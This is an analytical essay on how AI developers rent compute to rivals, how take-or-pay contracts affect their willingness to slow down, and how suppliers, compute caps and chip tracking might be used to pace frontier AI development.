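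Suppose a supplier and a buyer each own 10 gigawatts, and the prize is worth $100 billion to the supplier and $300 billion to the buyer. A gigawatt is worth $5 billion to the supplier and $15 billion to the buyer, so both gain at any price in between. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the supplier would earn $100 billion by renting out all 10 gigawatts and leaving the race, twice the $50 billion it could expect from staying in. The buyer's expected gain would rise from $150 billion to $200 billion after rent.

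A supplier that owns part of the buyer will accept a lower price, because it shares in the buyer's winnings. With a 10 percent stake, the supplier in the example would rent for as little as $3.9 billion a gigawatt. But if the prize were worth the same to both companies, they would have nothing to gain from a deal, however large the stake. Google's stake in Anthropic therefore doesn't by itself explain why Google rents it TPUs. Google must either expect Anthropic to make better use of the chips than it would, or value the cloud income for reasons the example omits.

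SpaceX has behaved partly like the developer in the example. According to *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* (Lange, 2026), Musk expected to use "maybe 10% of our compute" to train Grok. But SpaceX has not left the race. Its first chips are probably worth more to its researchers than its last ones, whereas every gigawatt in the example is worth the same. SpaceX can also take the chips back, because it has sold only temporary use of them.

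New supply could also bring a seller back into the race. Lange reports that SpaceX's managers expected new computing equipment to pay for itself in less than a year. If they are right and factories can make enough machines, SpaceX could use a year's rent to buy as many machines as it rented out.

### Do suppliers want their competitors to succeed?

Amazon's stake in Anthropic and SpaceX's reliance on its rent give both suppliers something to lose if Anthropic fails. Such interests probably discourage sabotage.

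Google has an interest in Anthropic's success because Anthropic rents computing capacity from it. Anthropic needs Google to keep its data centres running, but it gains nothing when Gemini wins customers. Take-or-pay contracts also weaken a supplier's interest in its customer's success while they last. If Gemini took customers from Claude next year, Anthropic would still owe Google its minimum payments, and Google would lose rent only if Anthropic could not pay or ordered less later.

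Even a supplier that wants a competing developer to succeed has little reason to want it to be careful, because the supplier earns more when the developer trains larger models and serves more users. A supplier that owns shares in the developer has slightly more reason, since a serious accident could make them worthless, but if its holding is small, it would bear little of that loss. These ties make developers less likely to cripple one another, but don't give them a reason to slow down.

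### How many developers stay in the race

Renting has kept some developers in the race. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have reached the frontier without it, and Anthropic's suppliers kept serving the company after the Pentagon told them to stop.

Renting out chips can also push a developer out of the race. SpaceX closed parts of Grok after it found that other companies would pay more for the chips, as the supplier does in the example above. The number of serious competitors may therefore stay about the same while the chips move to whichever competitor can earn the most from them. A later entrant has to outbid all of them.

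In most race models, adding competitors increases the danger. Gan finds that adding laboratories makes each one less willing to accept delay. In some versions of the model, each laboratory uses a smaller share of its compute for research as others join, but the total risk still rises. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners. Extra teams can then reduce risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

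### Orders made out of fear

Buyers have good reason to order early when late orders go unfilled. TSMC's chief executive doubts his customers' combined forecasts, which is good evidence that buyers ask for too much, but weaker evidence that developers end up with chips they cannot use.

Ordering more compute than a developer expects to need can make sense when a shortage would lose it much more than the compute costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, as Kahn reported. If each dollar of missing capacity loses it two dollars of sales, it should reserve enough to meet its middle forecast, with even odds of having too much or too little. If a shortage also sets back its next model, and the full loss is four dollars, it should reserve enough to meet demand in three outcomes out of four. It would then have spare capacity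 in most years, even though it had ordered the right amount.

Anthropic's most expensive mistake so far has been ordering too little compute, so it had to pay extra to get more at short notice. The clearest example of unused capacity is Colossus 1 before Anthropic rented it.

Over-buying is still mostly a prediction for AI. Signs of it would include developers renting out capacity they had ordered for themselves, or paying for idle machines. While compute is scarce, a developer with too much can usually find another user for it, which makes large orders safer and encourages more of them. Developers could no longer rely on this if several of them had spare machines at the same time.

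### What it costs a developer to slow down

Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors in October that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments. Anthropic also expected its growth rate to fall. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too, and that its business plan depended on AI that helps build better AI.

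A month later, Anthropic slowed down slightly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

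*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, calculated that six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the project thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued. Anthropic also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it continued this practice, the project expected a median delay of about two weeks for AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work.

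Anthropic's financial commitments did not prevent the delay, but this was a weak test of whether such commitments could prevent one. They come to about $8 billion every six weeks in the year from October 2026, and postponing a training run does not increase them. The company can use many of the same machines to serve customers or run safety experiments instead.

Take-or-pay commitments therefore make it costly to slow sales growth, but only indirectly costly to slow research. If customers still want the current model, moving chips from research to inference brings in money sooner. The developer loses revenue if a competitor then releases a better model and customers leave. Six weeks was short enough to avoid that, but a year might not be.

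Contracts with short notice periods make it cheaper for a developer to slow down. Anthropic could drop its SpaceX capacity during 2027, but it could not do the same with its capacity from Google, Amazon or Microsoft. As Anthropic replaces short-term compute with long contracts, it will find it harder to cut its capacity.

### Pacing development through suppliers

Several proposals from 2026 would "pace" AI development, or deliberately slow it without necessarily stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. It calls for laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve the next one. Lifland estimates that such a period would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months.

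Other proposals would limit how developers use compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capabilities research at 15 percent of each company's compute. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In Gan's model, which covers a different period, cutting the share from 50 to 15 percent adds only about seven months. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that developers might have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety work whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else.

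This kind of cap fits take-or-pay contracts better than a pause does. In an example by Larsen and Dean, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The developer keeps paying for the same machines and can earn more from them if it finds enough customers at a good price. Its suppliers lose nothing at first, though they might sell fewer chips later if slower progress reduced demand.

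Any such rule needs a reliable count of each developer's chips. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a company could evade almost any limit on research by using compute that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job, with the chip type and hours used, for independent auditors to check. They believe strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

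Suppliers could help auditors find missing chips. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything, their cloud companies' delivery records would show whether a log was complete. Google, Meta and SpaceX own large fleets of chips, so auditors would need records from chip designers or factories. Fewer companies control those earlier steps. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, measures this concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The cloud market scores 1,410 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of the work.

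International proposals rely on the same concentration of suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a system that would track every new AI chip from the factory to an approved data centre and normally forbid transfers anywhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would need to watch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training above a set size through controls on chip factories, distributors and users.

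Better information could also help developers stop voluntarily. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Each wants to continue while the percentage gain in profit from a further advance exceeds the added risk. If each immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops cannot count on the other to follow in time. A cloud company could notice the end of a large training run within days, so suppliers' records might shorten that delay.

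However, more information can make a race less safe. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know how close their competitors are. Fudenberg and Koh found that somewhat faster news can worsen the outcome when trust is moderate, because each firm then prefers to wait for the other to stop first. An auditor would do better to reveal whether a developer is keeping to its limit than to reveal how good its next model is.

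Suppliers might resist a limit less than one would expect. In the fixed-supply example, developers always spend half the prize on compute, so if a rule halved output to 5 gigawatts, the price would double and suppliers would still collect $200 billion. Suppliers that agreed to this among themselves would be running a cartel, so a government would have to order the limit. Nvidia has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement with five AI developers. Gan points out that the accord covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

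### Objections to using suppliers

Chips already get past existing controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, equal to about four fifths of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Smugglers would have more to gain if a limit made chips scarcer. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold, and that this advantage would shrink if production spread to more factories.

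A limit on new chips would also work slowly. Developers would keep the millions they already have, which usually last a few years, and could make progress through better methods. To slow developers quickly, a government would have to restrict how they use their existing chips. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that such limits are fairly easy to game. A company might report chips used for research as serving customers, and an auditor could struggle to tell the difference.

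China is the main political obstacle to a slowdown. According to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. Amodei conceded that the two countries might not be able to set a limit they could verify. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal from. That might protect the American lead for a while, but it would not stop China's own chip industry from growing. The AI Futures Project itself thinks that making the risk very small would take years and probably an agreement with China.

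The power to slow every developer could also be used against just one. Google could not fairly police Anthropic's training while training its own Gemini models, and any supplier that enforced a limit would learn more about its customers. A government agency would have no model of its own to protect, but the Pentagon tried to use Anthropic's suppliers against the company over a contract dispute. A system that tracked every chip would have made the Pentagon's order much easier to enforce.
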